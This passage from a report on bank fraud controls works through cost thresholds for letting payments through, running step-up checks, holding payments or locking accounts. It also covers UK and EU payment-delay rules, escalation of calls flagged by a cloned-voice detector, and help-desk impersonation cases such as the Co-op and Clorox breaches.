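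Receiving banks can also act before anyone complains, by blocking a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. The central bank counts this money separately from the 9%. When the simulator let every payment through, these early blocks recovered 15% of the stolen money, more than twice the 6.5% recovered by the official scheme, which relies on a complaint. Victims lost the remaining 78.5%. Zeimarani and colleagues tuned the simulator to match the official shares, so this result is more useful for comparing the two routes than as an independent test.

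Recovery has improved since. The old scheme blocked only the first account that received the money, according to Exame's *Como funcionam as novas regras do Pix para devolver dinheiro?* (2026). Version 2.0 also identifies where the money went next. It became mandatory on 2 February 2026, but banks faced no penalties for missing the deadline until 10 May, according to Gualter's *Versão 2.0 do mecanismo de devolução do PIX é obrigatória* (2026).

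The scheme returned 14.2% of accepted value from February to April. Some of that rise may reflect a change in the cases, since full refunds were fewer but much larger. The scheme has traced money through several layers of accounts since 11 May, according to a central bank statement in TNOnline's *BC deve lançar versão 2.0 do Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2026). Zeimarani and colleagues had no official results for this tracing, but they project that the scheme would recover about 24% of the contested money, based on an assumed number of layers.

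Low recovery makes it reasonable to stop a payment on weaker evidence. The average accepted claim in 2025 was for R$1,975. With 9% recovered, missing a fraud of that size costs about R$1,800, which is 20 times the roughly R$90 that the simulator assumes for wrongly refusing an honest payment of the same size. If the scheme recovered 90%, a missed fraud would cost only about twice as much as a wrongful refusal, and the bank could reasonably wait for better evidence.

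Pausing a payment is much easier to justify than locking an account for weeks. Brazilian rules let the payer's bank hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, so an honest customer's payment is delayed by an hour at most. Once the bank has stopped the payment, each extra day of a lock protects only what the thief could still reach, while the harm to the customer keeps growing.

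Blocking money doesn't guarantee that victims get it back. Between April 2021 and November 2025, people in India reported losing 52,969 crore rupees to online fraud (a crore is ten million), according to The New Indian Express' *MHA asks agencies to verify complaints before freezing bank accounts*. The authorities blocked about 14% of that (7,647 crore) but had returned only 0.3% (167 crore) to victims. The government has since told agencies to verify complaints before ordering freezes, partly because mistaken freezes were delaying salaries and blocking essential payments. Counting all blocked money as saved would greatly overstate the benefit of these freezes.

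### Refused payments, lost customers and closed accounts

Good data on wrongful refusals are much scarcer than data on fraud. Fraud victims dispute the charge, which creates a record, but an honest shopper whose payment fails often just leaves, as the fraud-prevention vendor SEON points out in *False Declines*. SEON nonetheless estimates that wrongly declined payments cost $213 billion worldwide in 2025. Another vendor, ClearSale, estimates roughly $443 billion a year in *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation*. Both companies benefit from a large number, and one estimate is about twice the other, so neither is much use in a cost model.

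There is little independent evidence. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), a report from the research firm Javelin, found that about 1 in 15 consumers had a legitimate payment declined as suspected fraud in 2017. This figure is old, and it measures the share of consumers affected, not the share of payments that banks and shops wrongly refuse. The UK evaluation drew on data from banks and other payment firms, but the firms did not provide comparable figures on false positives, how often they held payments or how many legitimate payments they delayed.

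Customers may leave after either kind of error. CU Times' *Half of consumers abandon online retailers after fraud incidents survey finds* (2019) reports a survey in which 49% said they do not return to an online retailer after a fraud incident, and 30% had had an order declined. Survey answers about loyalty are weak evidence of what customers do, but they are a good reason to count lost business for both missed attacks and wrongful locks. Vendors' estimates of the cost of false declines count only the business lost through those declines.

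For closed accounts, the best figures come from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. It received 3,858 complaints linked to account closures in 2023/24, up 44% in a year, according to City AM's *Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year*. The share it upheld rose to 36%, from 27% or less in earlier years. An upheld complaint is stronger evidence than a newspaper story because an independent body has reviewed the case. But the 36% isn't an error rate for closures, because many customers never complain and the bank's fault may have been poor notice or a bad explanation.

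### Who pays for each error

The customer bears most of the cost of a wrongful lock, and even the UK's compensation for delayed payments does not cover wider losses. Who pays for missed fraud depends on the type of payment and the country. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) shows that the rate at which US debit cardholders lose money to fraud kept rising in data up to 2023.

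The UK has moved much of the cost of APP scams to banks. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. The rules exclude some payments, including international payments and transfers to crypto exchanges. In the first 18 months, banks reimbursed 88% of the money lost in scams covered by the rules, or £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the share reimbursed across all APP scams rose from 54% to 65%.

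Before the change, a receiving bank generally owed victims nothing and had little financial reason to look for mule accounts. Now it has a reason to lock them, and it may lock honest customers' accounts too. Suppose £1,000 arrives in Dana's account and the bank sees a 20% chance that it came from a scam. Locking the account would preserve the money for the victim, and one day is enough to check the payment. If the money came from a scam, the sending and receiving banks each avoid a £500 reimbursement, so the lock saves each of them £100 on average. Checking costs £20 in staff time. There is an 80% chance that Dana is innocent, in which case her own share of the cost is £25 for a one-day lock or £400 for a two-week one.

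| Average gain or loss | One-day lock | Two-week lock |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving bank: reimbursement avoided, less staff time | +£80 | +£80 |
| Sending bank: reimbursement avoided | +£100 | +£100 |
| Dana, if innocent | −£20 | −£320 |
| Everyone together | +£160 | −£140 |

The reimbursement rule gives the receiving bank a financial reason to lock the account but not to finish quickly, because the bank gains £80 whether the lock lasts one day or two weeks. Under the old arrangement, it would have spent £20 on checks and saved nothing, so it might have skipped even the one-day lock, which leaves everyone together £160 better off.

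The effect on outgoing payments is more mixed. Many large banks had already promised to refund scam victims under a voluntary code, and they reimbursed between 49% and 85% of losses by value. Some now pay a smaller share, which may weaken their incentive to stop scam payments.

Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams fell by about £73 million a year. By its estimate, consumers gained £34 million of that and banks gained the other £39 million, which they would otherwise have reimbursed to customers. Banks and other payment firms also reported more warnings, holds and freezes. One said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and some froze entire accounts even when they thought the holder was an unwitting money mule. Another said it held more payments at first but held fewer genuine ones as its checks improved.

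The evaluators judged the risk of customers losing access to banking to be limited, though they relied partly on large banks' own statements. They also concluded in Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that the fall in scams probably outweighed the banks' costs and any shift of fraud to payments outside the rules. This comparison leaves out the cost of delays and freezes to honest customers, for which there were no usable figures. The evaluation is good evidence that the rules reduced fraud, but it can't show whether UK banks now lock too many accounts.

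Regulators can also make banks pay for wrongful locks, but the Wells Fargo settlement came six years after the practice ended, too late to shorten any of those freezes. A daily payment would work faster. If the bank in the example owed Dana £15 for each day of a wrongful lock, its average gain from a one-day lock would fall only from £80 to £68, while a two-week lock would go from an average gain of £80 to an average loss of £88.

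## Choosing between letting through, checking, holding and locking

Once a bank has estimated how likely an attack is and what each kind of error costs, it can choose the response with the lowest average cost. If it can only lock the account or let the case through, the choice depends on whether the probability of an attack is above a single threshold. Step-up checks and holds cost less in doubtful cases, so when they are available, a lock makes sense only on much stronger evidence.

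### The threshold for a lock

Write p for the probability that a case is an attack, C_FN for the cost of a false negative and C_FP for the cost of a false positive. Letting the case through does harm only if it is an attack, so the average cost is p × C_FN. A lock does harm only if the user is legitimate, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The lock is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

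Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

lock when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack costs £2,000 and a wrongful lock costs £300, the bank should lock an account when the probability of an attack is above 300 ÷ 2,300, or about 13%. Of every 100 customers locked out at that threshold, about 87 would be honest, but missing the 13 attacks would have cost about as much as the 87 wrongful locks.

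The threshold is 50% only if both errors are equally bad. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues criticise earlier research on sharing decisions between software and people for treating all errors as equally bad. Several of these researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection.

The costs also vary from case to case, so the threshold does too. In the earlier example, £1,000 that might have come from a scam arrived in Dana's account. If she was innocent, a one-day lock would cost her and the bank £45, and a two-week lock would cost them £420. The rule gives a threshold of about 4% for the one-day lock and 30% for the two-week lock, so a 20% suspicion would justify only the one-day lock.

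The rule assumes, among other things, that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases rated at 20% are attacks. A score of 80 out of 100 may not mean an 80% chance of an attack. A calibrated detector can also lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a voice detector on recordings of which half are fake, and the detector gives a call a 90% probability of being fake, or odds of 9 to 1. On a phone line with 1 attack per 999 genuine calls, the bank has to multiply those odds by 1/999, which leaves a probability of about 0.9%. A bank that used the 90% figure without this correction would lock the account when it should let the call through.

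The rule also assumes that the bank knows the costs, though its estimates can be somewhat wrong. Halving the cost of a wrongful lock to £150 lowers the threshold to 7%, and doubling it to £600 raises it to 23%. The rule also treats a correct lock as free, although locking out a thief usually locks out the owner too. The bank can account for this by setting C_FN to the harm from a missed attack minus the harm from a correct lock. The most unrealistic assumption is that the bank has no options besides locking and letting through.

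### Adding a step-up check

The idea of letting software leave uncertain cases undecided dates to 1970, according to Alves and colleagues. In their setting, those cases go to a person. A step-up check instead asks the user for more evidence.

Suppose a check costs a genuine user £35 on average and each attack costs £400 on average despite the check. These averages could arise as follows. The check takes £5 worth of every genuine user's time, and 10% of them fail it and end up with a £300 lock, which adds £30. One attacker in five passes and does £2,000 of damage, which averages £400 per attack. The three responses then cost:

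- let through: 2,000p
- check: 35(1 − p) + 400p
- lock: 300(1 − p)

Checking is cheaper than letting the case through when 35(1 − p) + 400p < 2,000p. Subtracting 400p from both sides leaves 35(1 − p) < 1,600p, so p must be above 35 ÷ 1,635, or about 2.1%.

Checking is cheaper than locking when 35(1 − p) + 400p < 300(1 − p). This simplifies to 400p < 265(1 − p), so p has to be below 265 ÷ 665, or about 40%. The bank should therefore let cases through when p is below about 2%, check them when it is between 2% and 40%, and lock accounts only when it is above 40%.

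| Probability of attack | Let through | Check | Lock | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £20 | £39 | £297 | Let through |
| 5% | £100 | £53 | £285 | Check |
| 13% | £260 | £82 | £261 | Check |
| 30% | £600 | £145 | £210 | Check |
| 50% | £1,000 | £218 | £150 | Lock |

The check saves the most at around 13%, where the two actions in the two-action rule differ least. It also suits the voice detector whose alerts were right 4.5% of the time, at least if the bank has no information more specific than that average.

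A check is useful only if its result could change what the bank does next. Among 1,000 cases with a 5% probability of attack, 50 involve attackers and 950 involve genuine users. If 40 of the attackers and 95 of the genuine users fail the check, the probability of an attack among those who fail is 40 ÷ 135, or 30%, which is above the 13% threshold for a lock under the two-action rule. Among those who pass, it is about 1%, so the bank can let them through. If the probability before the check is well below 2%, the check would not change the decision, because even a failure would leave the probability under 13%. The same is true well above 40%, where even a pass would leave it over 13%.

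The largest cost of the check comes from the 95 genuine users who fail it, and a bank may not know how many of its genuine users would fail. In the next table, only the share of genuine users who fail changes.

| Genuine users who fail | Average cost to a genuine user | Check above | Lock above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £11 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 10% | £35 | 2.1% | 40% |
| 20% | £65 | 3.9% | 37% |
| 50% | £155 | 8.8% | 27% |
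| 78% | £239 | 13% | 13% |

Raising the failure rate from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the lower threshold but moves the upper one by only three percentage points. The lower threshold affects far more people, because most cases have a low probability of attack. The upper threshold depends more on how many attackers pass. If half of them passed instead of a fifth, the bank should lock accounts when the probability of attack is above 21%.

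For other figures, write g for the average cost of a check to a genuine user and a for the average loss per attack despite the check. The formulas become:

check when p > g ÷ (g + C_FN − a)

lock when p > (C_FP − g) ÷ (C_FP − g + a)

Checking is the cheapest action over some range only if g ÷ C_FP + a ÷ C_FN is less than 1. In the example the sum is 0.32, well below that limit. If 78% of genuine users failed the check, the sum would be almost exactly 1, and the bank would be back to choosing between two actions.

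### How well step-up checks work

*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) reports that an early Google study, from 2019, found that login challenges stopped up to 94% of hijacking attempts that began with phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password) and 100% of automated attempts. If a bank's check stopped 94% of attacks, the average loss per attack in the example would fall from £400 to £120, and the bank should lock an account only when the probability of an attack is above about 69%.

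Designing around that figure now would be risky, because "up to" describes a best case and attackers have had seven years to adapt. The European Parliament (2026) warns in its text of the planned EU payment rules that fraudsters can take control of the whole process by which a customer consents and proves identity. The type of check matters too. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* cites research showing that a code sent by email is the usual challenge after a suspicious login. An attacker who also controls the mailbox will pass this check, and an owner who has lost access to it will fail.

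Later research looked more closely at how often such systems bother genuine users. Risk-based authentication compares each login with the user's earlier ones, for example by location, and asks for more proof of identity when something looks unusual. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) studied a website whose users logged in an average of about 12 times. Even at settings that blocked almost all naive attackers, the typical genuine user almost never had to do anything extra. This was also mostly true at settings that blocked attackers who hid their location with a VPN.

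*Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) found much more friction on a large online service. Blocking 99.5% of naive attackers meant asking the average genuine user for more proof of identity at every second login. To block at least 83% of the most carefully targeted attacks, the service would have had to ask at every login, whatever the risk score.

The difference is probably largely due to how often people log in. Users of the large service had logged in only 3.8 times on average, so the system had little history to compare against. In both studies, requests became rarer as the history grew. A bank with daily users can therefore expect results closer to those of the first study, while a pension provider whose customers log in once a year can expect results closer to those of the second.

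Since genuine users face a check at the same threshold, a "blocked" attacker in these studies is one who has to pass the check, and some attackers would pass. The request rates also don't show how many account owners fail, which is the most important number for the cost model. Someone who logs in 20 times a year and faces a check every second time takes 10 checks. If each check has an independent 10% chance of failure, there is a 65% chance of at least one lockout that year. At 1% per check, the chance is still almost 10%. Failures would actually cluster among people who have changed their phone number or can't receive codes, so some people would be locked out repeatedly and most never.

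A bank can estimate the failure rate by following up a random sample of failed checks and using another method to find out who made each attempt. It shouldn't count everyone who gives up as an attacker, because an honest customer whose phone is out of reach may also give up.

### Holding a payment

An identity check does not stop a scam in which the real customer makes the payment, because she has her phone, knows her PIN and passes. In the formulas, the average loss per attack is then the full £2,000, the sum is above 1, and a check is never the cheapest response. The bank needs time to find out why she is paying, and a hold provides that time.

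The same calculation works for holds. Suppose a hold costs an honest payer and the bank £25 on average, and the bank's enquiries stop 60% of scams, reducing the average loss to £800 per attempted scam. If a lock still costs £300, the bank should hold the payment when the probability of a scam is above 2% and lock the account when it is above about 26%. These figures are invented, but a short hold will usually have a low threshold because it costs most legitimate payers so little.

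The UK's four-day power to delay suspicious payments comes from HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which took effect on 30 October 2024. It covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer has authorised, except those started by or through the recipient, such as card payments to a shop. The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police, and decide whether to send the money. Weekends don't count, so the bank can delay an order that arrives on a Thursday until the following Wednesday at the latest.

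Firms asked the FCA what they should do if they are still suspicious at the end of the fourth day but have found nothing to confirm their suspicion. The FCA answered that delaying a payment doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse it. Banks therefore have to decide in advance which unresolved payments they will send and which they have grounds to refuse.

The EU has agreed on a stricter system that is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, but on 19 November Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) still listed the European Parliament's vote as pending. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives the vote a provisional date of 14 December. If the EU publishes the text in early 2027, the main fraud rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

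Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. It must then tell the payer what information it needs, explain the risk it sees and make all reasonable efforts to reach them before the deadline. The bank cannot refuse a payment solely because of the result of an automatic check on the recipient's name, or solely because the payment is unusual.

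| | UK (in force) | EU (agreed, not yet law) |
|---|---|---|
| When the bank suspects fraud | It may delay the payment | It must suspend the payment |
| Time limit | End of the fourth business day after receipt | End of the next business day, or one day more for paper orders |
| Instant payments | No exception from the power to delay | Ten seconds to decide, with no duty to contact the payer first |
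| If the bank had good reason to suspect fraud but sent the payment | The general reimbursement rules apply | The payer bears no loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently |
| Suspicious incoming payments | No new power to delay | The receiving bank may return the money, and must if the evidence is clear |

Money-laundering law can override the EU deadline. It can also delay incoming payments in the UK, where the recipient should normally have the money within two hours, according to the law firm Freshfields.

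EU banks get less time than UK banks but have a stronger reason to act, because they pay if they ignore their own suspicions and have to prove that they followed the rule. They will probably suspend more payments and resolve them faster. It is less certain that they can resolve them well in a day, since a victim who trusts the fraudster may not answer the phone.

For instant euro transfers, the EU rules leave almost no time for a hold. Ten seconds isn't long enough to phone anyone, so the bank has to send or refuse, and the two-action rule applies again. A refusal does much less harm than a lock if the customer can easily try again. If a refusal costs an honest payer £50, the threshold is 50 ÷ 2,050, or 2.4%. The cost is many times higher if the payer loses a flat because the deposit was refused. The EU text requires the bank to tell the payer within ten seconds why it refused and how to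 get the decision corrected, unless another law forbids this. Under the European Parliament's text, a refusal based solely on automated processing is also allowed only with safeguards for the customer's rights and interests.

The EU also imposes some delays that don't depend on a detector. When a customer raises a spending limit remotely, the increase will take four hours to apply by default. A banking app that an existing customer activates remotely on another device will also take four hours to start working. The European Parliament explains that without such a delay, a fraudster could talk a victim into raising the limit and take the larger sum immediately. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out, but that change is also delayed, so a fraudster can't switch it off during a phone call. Every customer who changes phones faces the same small inconvenience, regardless of their accent or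 any unusual payments.

### Objections to delay

A hold can warn the attacker. A thief who has broken into an account may see that a payment is pending and try a smaller one, or move to another account. The bank can reduce this risk by also holding similar payments and by contacting the owner on a number that nobody has changed recently. Even without these precautions, holding the payment is usually better for the victim than sending it to keep the bank's suspicion secret, because the thief doesn't receive the money while it is held.

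In a scam, the bank has to talk to the payer because it needs to persuade them. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister announcing the UK change in March 2024 said it would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell". Firms told the FCA that simply refusing a payment may fail because a customer who trusts the fraudster can pay through another bank. The FCA confirmed that the rules don't prevent a bank from using the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying.

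The warning does damage when the payer is part of the crime, because it gives them time to move other money. Under the EU text, the bank must not reveal that it is making or considering a money-laundering report, but the payer should still understand the risk the bank has identified. Staff will need careful scripts to explain the risk without revealing the report.

The other objection is that delays hurt honest people with urgent payments. Home of Direct Commerce's *Do banks really need to exercise 72 hour payments delay for fraud*, a trade opinion piece, warns of late fees, damaged credit records and businesses running short of cash. Of these, UK banks have to cover only the late fees. The industry body EMA (2023) argued for a firm time limit on delays, even when the customer doesn't respond, and for the customer's right to send the money anyway after an adequate warning. The time limit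 is now law, but the right to insist is harder to accept in full because fraudsters try to get their victims to insist.

Banks may well be delaying too many payments. Payment Expert (2026) cites a survey by the UK Cryptoasset Business Council in which UK banks blocked or delayed about 40% of cryptocurrency transactions, and an estimated 35% of affected customers switched banks. The council represents an industry that wants fewer blocks, and the 40% figure includes short delays as well as refusals, and scams as well as honest purchases. But if banks are stopping payments because of the type of recipient rather than the facts of the case, that is close to what the FCA warned against when it distinguished unusual payments from suspicious ones. In its priorities for 2026, the regulator also asks banks to review whether their account freezes cause unnecessary harm, according to the law firm Browne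 Jacobson.

The cost model can take urgency into account. Suppose that delaying an honest payment would cost £400 instead of £25, and that locking the account, which would also stop the payment, would cost £800. If enquiries still stop 60% of scams, the bank should hold the payment only when the probability of a scam is above 25%, compared with 2% for an ordinary payment, and lock the account when it is above 33%. The bank should therefore let most urgent payments through without a hold.

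It is hard to tell which payments are urgent. Fraudsters tell their victims to hurry, so a customer's claim that a payment can't wait is weak evidence that the payment is legitimate, and may even suggest a scam. Some claims are easy to verify, though. If the customer is buying a house, the bank can look up the solicitor's number itself, ring to confirm the account details and the deadline, and release the money the same afternoon.

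## Escalating a suspicious call to a supervisor

When a detector flags a phone call, the caller is usually still on the line, and the agent has to say something. The obvious next step is to bring in a supervisor, who may have the authority to pause a request or make an exception, a fuller view of the account's history, and more time than an agent with a queue of callers. The supervisor's opinion of the voice is much less useful, because people are not very good at telling cloned voices from real ones.

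### How well people recognise a cloned voice

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, published in May 2026, reports on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. Each round played one clip, which was genuine half the time and otherwise came from one of 138 speech generators. Players could replay the clip before choosing "real" or "fake". The typical player was right about 67% of the time. Among those who rated their IT skills as expert, the figure was about 72%.

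Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real speech. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were about 73%, so players seem to have become more suspicious of everything they hear. They found fakes from commercial generators hardest, recognising 61.3% of them. Practice raised accuracy from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth. However, the game revealed the right answer every time, while a supervisor often doesn't find out whether a call was fake.

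On the example phone line, the detector raises 2,093 alerts per 100,000 calls, of which 95 are attacks. If supervisors judged flagged calls as well as these players judged clips, they would recognise 68 of the attacks but also mistake 717 of the 1,998 genuine callers for fakes. A caller they judged to be fake would have a 9% chance of being an attacker, up from 4.5% before they listened. The true gain is probably smaller, because a bad line that leads the detector to flag a real voice as synthetic may also make that voice sound odd to a person.

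The players were volunteers listening to strangers in a web browser, so supervisors could do better or worse than they did. Supervisors could expose a recording by asking questions, but ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* reports that attackers can now clone a voice live and answer them. Attackers may also add sirens or station announcements, which give the listener an innocent reason for anything that sounds wrong.

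The researchers suggest asking people about clips a detector is unsure about, because people and detectors make different mistakes. Their average results give this suggestion only limited support. Their detector was least accurate on speech from generators that work like language models, at 83.7%, but people were less accurate on the same group, at 65.9%.

### Confirming by a second route

The supervisor can do much more with evidence from outside the call. The usual ways to get it are to ring the customer on a number the bank already holds or to send a request to the bank's app.

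Suppose the bank rings the registered number after every alert. Of the genuine callers, 80% answer and confirm the request, and the rest don't answer. If the call was an attack, the real customer answers and denies making it 55% of the time, nobody answers 40% of the time, and the attacker controls the phone and confirms 5% of the time. These percentages are invented. The table compares the results of calling back with those of a supervisor judging the voice.

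| What the bank learns | Attackers | Genuine callers | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor thinks the voice is fake | 68 | 717 | 9% |
| Supervisor thinks the voice is real | 27 | 1,281 | 2% |
| Customer confirms on the registered number | 5 | 1,598 | 0.3% |
| Customer denies making the call | 52 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Nobody answers | 38 | 400 | 9% |

A confirmation or a denial settles most cases. If the call goes unanswered, the bank is about as unsure as it was after listening to the voice, so it needs to try something else.

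The bank itself has to choose the second channel it uses to verify a request. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, citing Reuters, describes how fraudsters took about €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank, of which around €36 million is still missing. In February 2026 the bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of the parent company, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request, but the fraudsters controlled both channels. The scheme would probably have failed if the chairman had called the chief executive on a number he already had.

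An incoming call that displays the registered number doesn't confirm the caller's identity, because attackers can fake the number shown. The bank has to hang up and dial the registered number itself. Even then, an attacker may have persuaded the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card, or persuaded the bank to change it the week before. If the number was changed recently, the bank should confirm through the previous number or the app instead.

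Calling back also doesn't help if a scammer is coaching the real customer, so those payments need the hold and the conversation described earlier.

### Score alone, or score and request together

The simplest rule is to escalate every call that scores above a threshold. However, this rule sends supervisors many calls in which little is at stake, and it misses attackers who use their own voices.

The second weakness, that a detector of synthetic speech misses hackers who use their own voices, may be the larger one. Whittaker, a journalist who has reported on hacking groups for years, writes in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions* (2026) that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. His main example is Odido, a Dutch phone company that lost the personal data of more than six million people in 2026. The hacker rang a customer support agent and used a fake login page to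 capture the agent's password. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would have given that call a low score, because the hacker's voice was real. The police later released a reconstruction of the call with that voice, hoping that someone would recognise it.

Such calls are common. Hurley's *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker* cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that voice phishing accounted for 11% of the intrusions it recorded in 2025, and email phishing for 6%. Another firm, CrowdStrike, found that incidents doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. These figures cover break-ins at organisations, so they don't measure how often attackers call a bank's customer line.

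To compare the rules, suppose that callers request something risky, such as a new phone number or a password reset, in 9,000 of the 100,000 calls, and that 90 of the 100 attackers make such a request. The detector still catches 95% of cloned voices and flags 2% of natural ones, and the 2% rate also applies to attackers who use their own voices.

| Rule | Calls affected | Attackers affected if all use cloned voices | Attackers affected if half use their own voices |
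|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every high score | About 2,090 | 95 | 48 or 49 |
| Escalate high scores on risky requests only | About 260 | 86 | 44 |
| Confirm every risky request by a second route | 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

Adding the caller's request to the rule cuts escalations by almost nine-tenths and loses only about a tenth of the attackers, most of whom were asking for something that would do little damage. At 15 minutes per escalation, supervisors would spend 66 hours instead of 523. But only the last rule still works when attackers stop using cloned voices.

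That rule affects many more calls. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, estimate that a callback adds about three minutes, so staff would need 450 hours to ring all 9,000 callers. If four in five customers confirmed in the app instead, this would fall to 90 hours. A bank can therefore decide whether to require confirmation based on the request, and use the score to decide whether a supervisor should join the call.

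| Request | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Balance enquiry | Answer after the usual questions | Ask one more question, or show the balance in the app |
| Ordinary payment to a known recipient | Pay | Step-up check |
| Large payment, or a new recipient | Confirm by a second route | Pause, supervisor and second route |
| New phone number or password reset | Confirm by a second route | Pause, supervisor and second route |

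A stranger who learns a customer's balance invades her privacy and may use the figure to sound convincing on a later call, but he can't take money with it. If he gets the phone number on the account changed, he will receive the codes and calls that the bank uses to check everything else. If the detector returns no result, the bank can follow the low-score column, because risky requests in that column still need confirmation.

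### The procedure in order

The call flow should trigger an escalation based on the score, the requested action, the amount, and recent changes to the account. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest a warning light on the payment screen that turns yellow or red when a payment is large for that customer, goes to a risky recipient, or is one of an unusual number of payments. They would also require a call to a number on file for any payment over $500,000, and a second approval for a change to the recipient's details on such a payment. A bank for ordinary households needs a far lower limit, set relative to the account, since £300 is all that Dana has. A new phone number last week and a new recipient today should together trigger an escalation even if each would pass alone, because a thief needs the new number to get away with paying the new recipient.

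The agent should say that this kind of request needs another confirmation, what will be on hold until then, and how long it should take. The agent need not mention a voice score, because most flagged callers are honest and an attacker who hears that his voice raised the alarm will adjust it. The agent also shouldn't read out the registered number or ask the caller for a different one. The caller may be just as suspicious of an offer to call back, so the agent can let her call the number on her card instead. This protects her from a fraudster posing as the bank, but it doesn't prove her identity to the bank.

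The bank should pause the requested action and any change that would let an attacker pass the confirmation, such as a new phone number, email address, password or device. Card purchases, bill payments and incoming wages can continue. If the customer then denies making the call, the bank has much stronger evidence of an attack and can consider locking the account.

To confirm the request, the agent or supervisor calls the customer's registered number or sends an app message that states exactly what the customer would be approving, such as a change to a phone number ending in 42. The message needs a button for "I didn't ask for this", because the bank learns very little if the customer ignores an unexpected request.

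The supervisor decides whether a paused request goes ahead, and the agent can't complete it alone. The supervisor should not be able to skip the second route because a caller sounds convincing or important. Jagtiani and colleagues aim for a decision within 15 minutes of the flag. An attacker gains nothing while the request is paused, so this deadline mainly spares honest callers a long wait. Staff then record the reason for the alert, whom they rang, on which number, what happened and what they decided. Jagtiani and colleagues want such a record for at least 95% of flagged payments and would have the payment system block any flagged payment without one.

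These targets come from a plan for a hypothetical bank, not from a trial. Legitimate large payments may take 15 to 20 minutes to verify, by the plan's own estimate.

If no supervisor is free, the agent can still make the call back, because dialling a number on file takes no special judgement. If the customer confirms, the agent should be able to complete all but the largest requests under a rule written in advance. Otherwise the request stays on pause and the bank tells the caller when a supervisor will ring by. If that time passes without a decision, an unconfirmed new phone number should stay off the account, and the customer keeps the old one and can try again. A payment should fall under the rules for holds, which have their own deadline. The bank should never lock an account because no supervisor was available, since that is not evidence against the caller.

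Banks can test all of this with staged calls. Jagtiani and colleagues propose drills with synthetic voices that check whether staff use the number on file and keep to the payment limits, even when the caller sounds like a senior executive. They propose fixing and retesting any gaps within 30 days. The drills should also include simulated calls from genuine customers who have lost their phones, because staff could pass every fake-executive test by refusing everyone.

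### Help desks that let the attacker in

The best-documented failures come from company help desks, which reset passwords for employees much as banks do for customers. In April 2025 attackers broke into the Co-op, a British retailer. Its chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, told MPs that they had impersonated an employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the account reset (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *UK economic security*, 2025). They began to misuse the account about an hour later, and the Co-op's systems raised an alarm within minutes, but the attackers still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

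Elsey did not mention a cloned voice. A supervisor who listened in would have heard a caller give the right answers, and might well have approved the reset. A message to the employee's existing phone would have been more likely to stop the attacker, because the real employee would have had up to an hour to object before the misuse began. The chair of Marks & Spencer, another retailer attacked that month, told MPs that its attacker also got in through "sophisticated impersonation", according to the BBC's *Hackers tried to 'destroy' M&S, chair tells MPs*.

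Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, is suing Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk, alleging that staff gave out passwords without checking who was calling. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript from the lawsuit in which a hacker says he has no password and the agent offers to provide one. Clorox alleges that staff did not even ask for an employee number or a manager's name. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and that it had performed them reasonably. It blamed Clorox's own security.

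If Clorox is right, almost any supervisor would have stopped those calls. But its complaint also alleges that the help desk changed the phone numbers that received login codes and reset employees' multifactor authentication, the proof of identity a login requires besides a password, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). A careless call back to the number on file could then have reached the hackers. The US cyber agency CISA warns that Scattered Spider, the group linked to these retail attacks, asks for such changes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook*. A help desk should therefore treat a request to change a phone number or reset multifactor authentication as at least as serious as a request for a password.

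### Genuine callers with no other route

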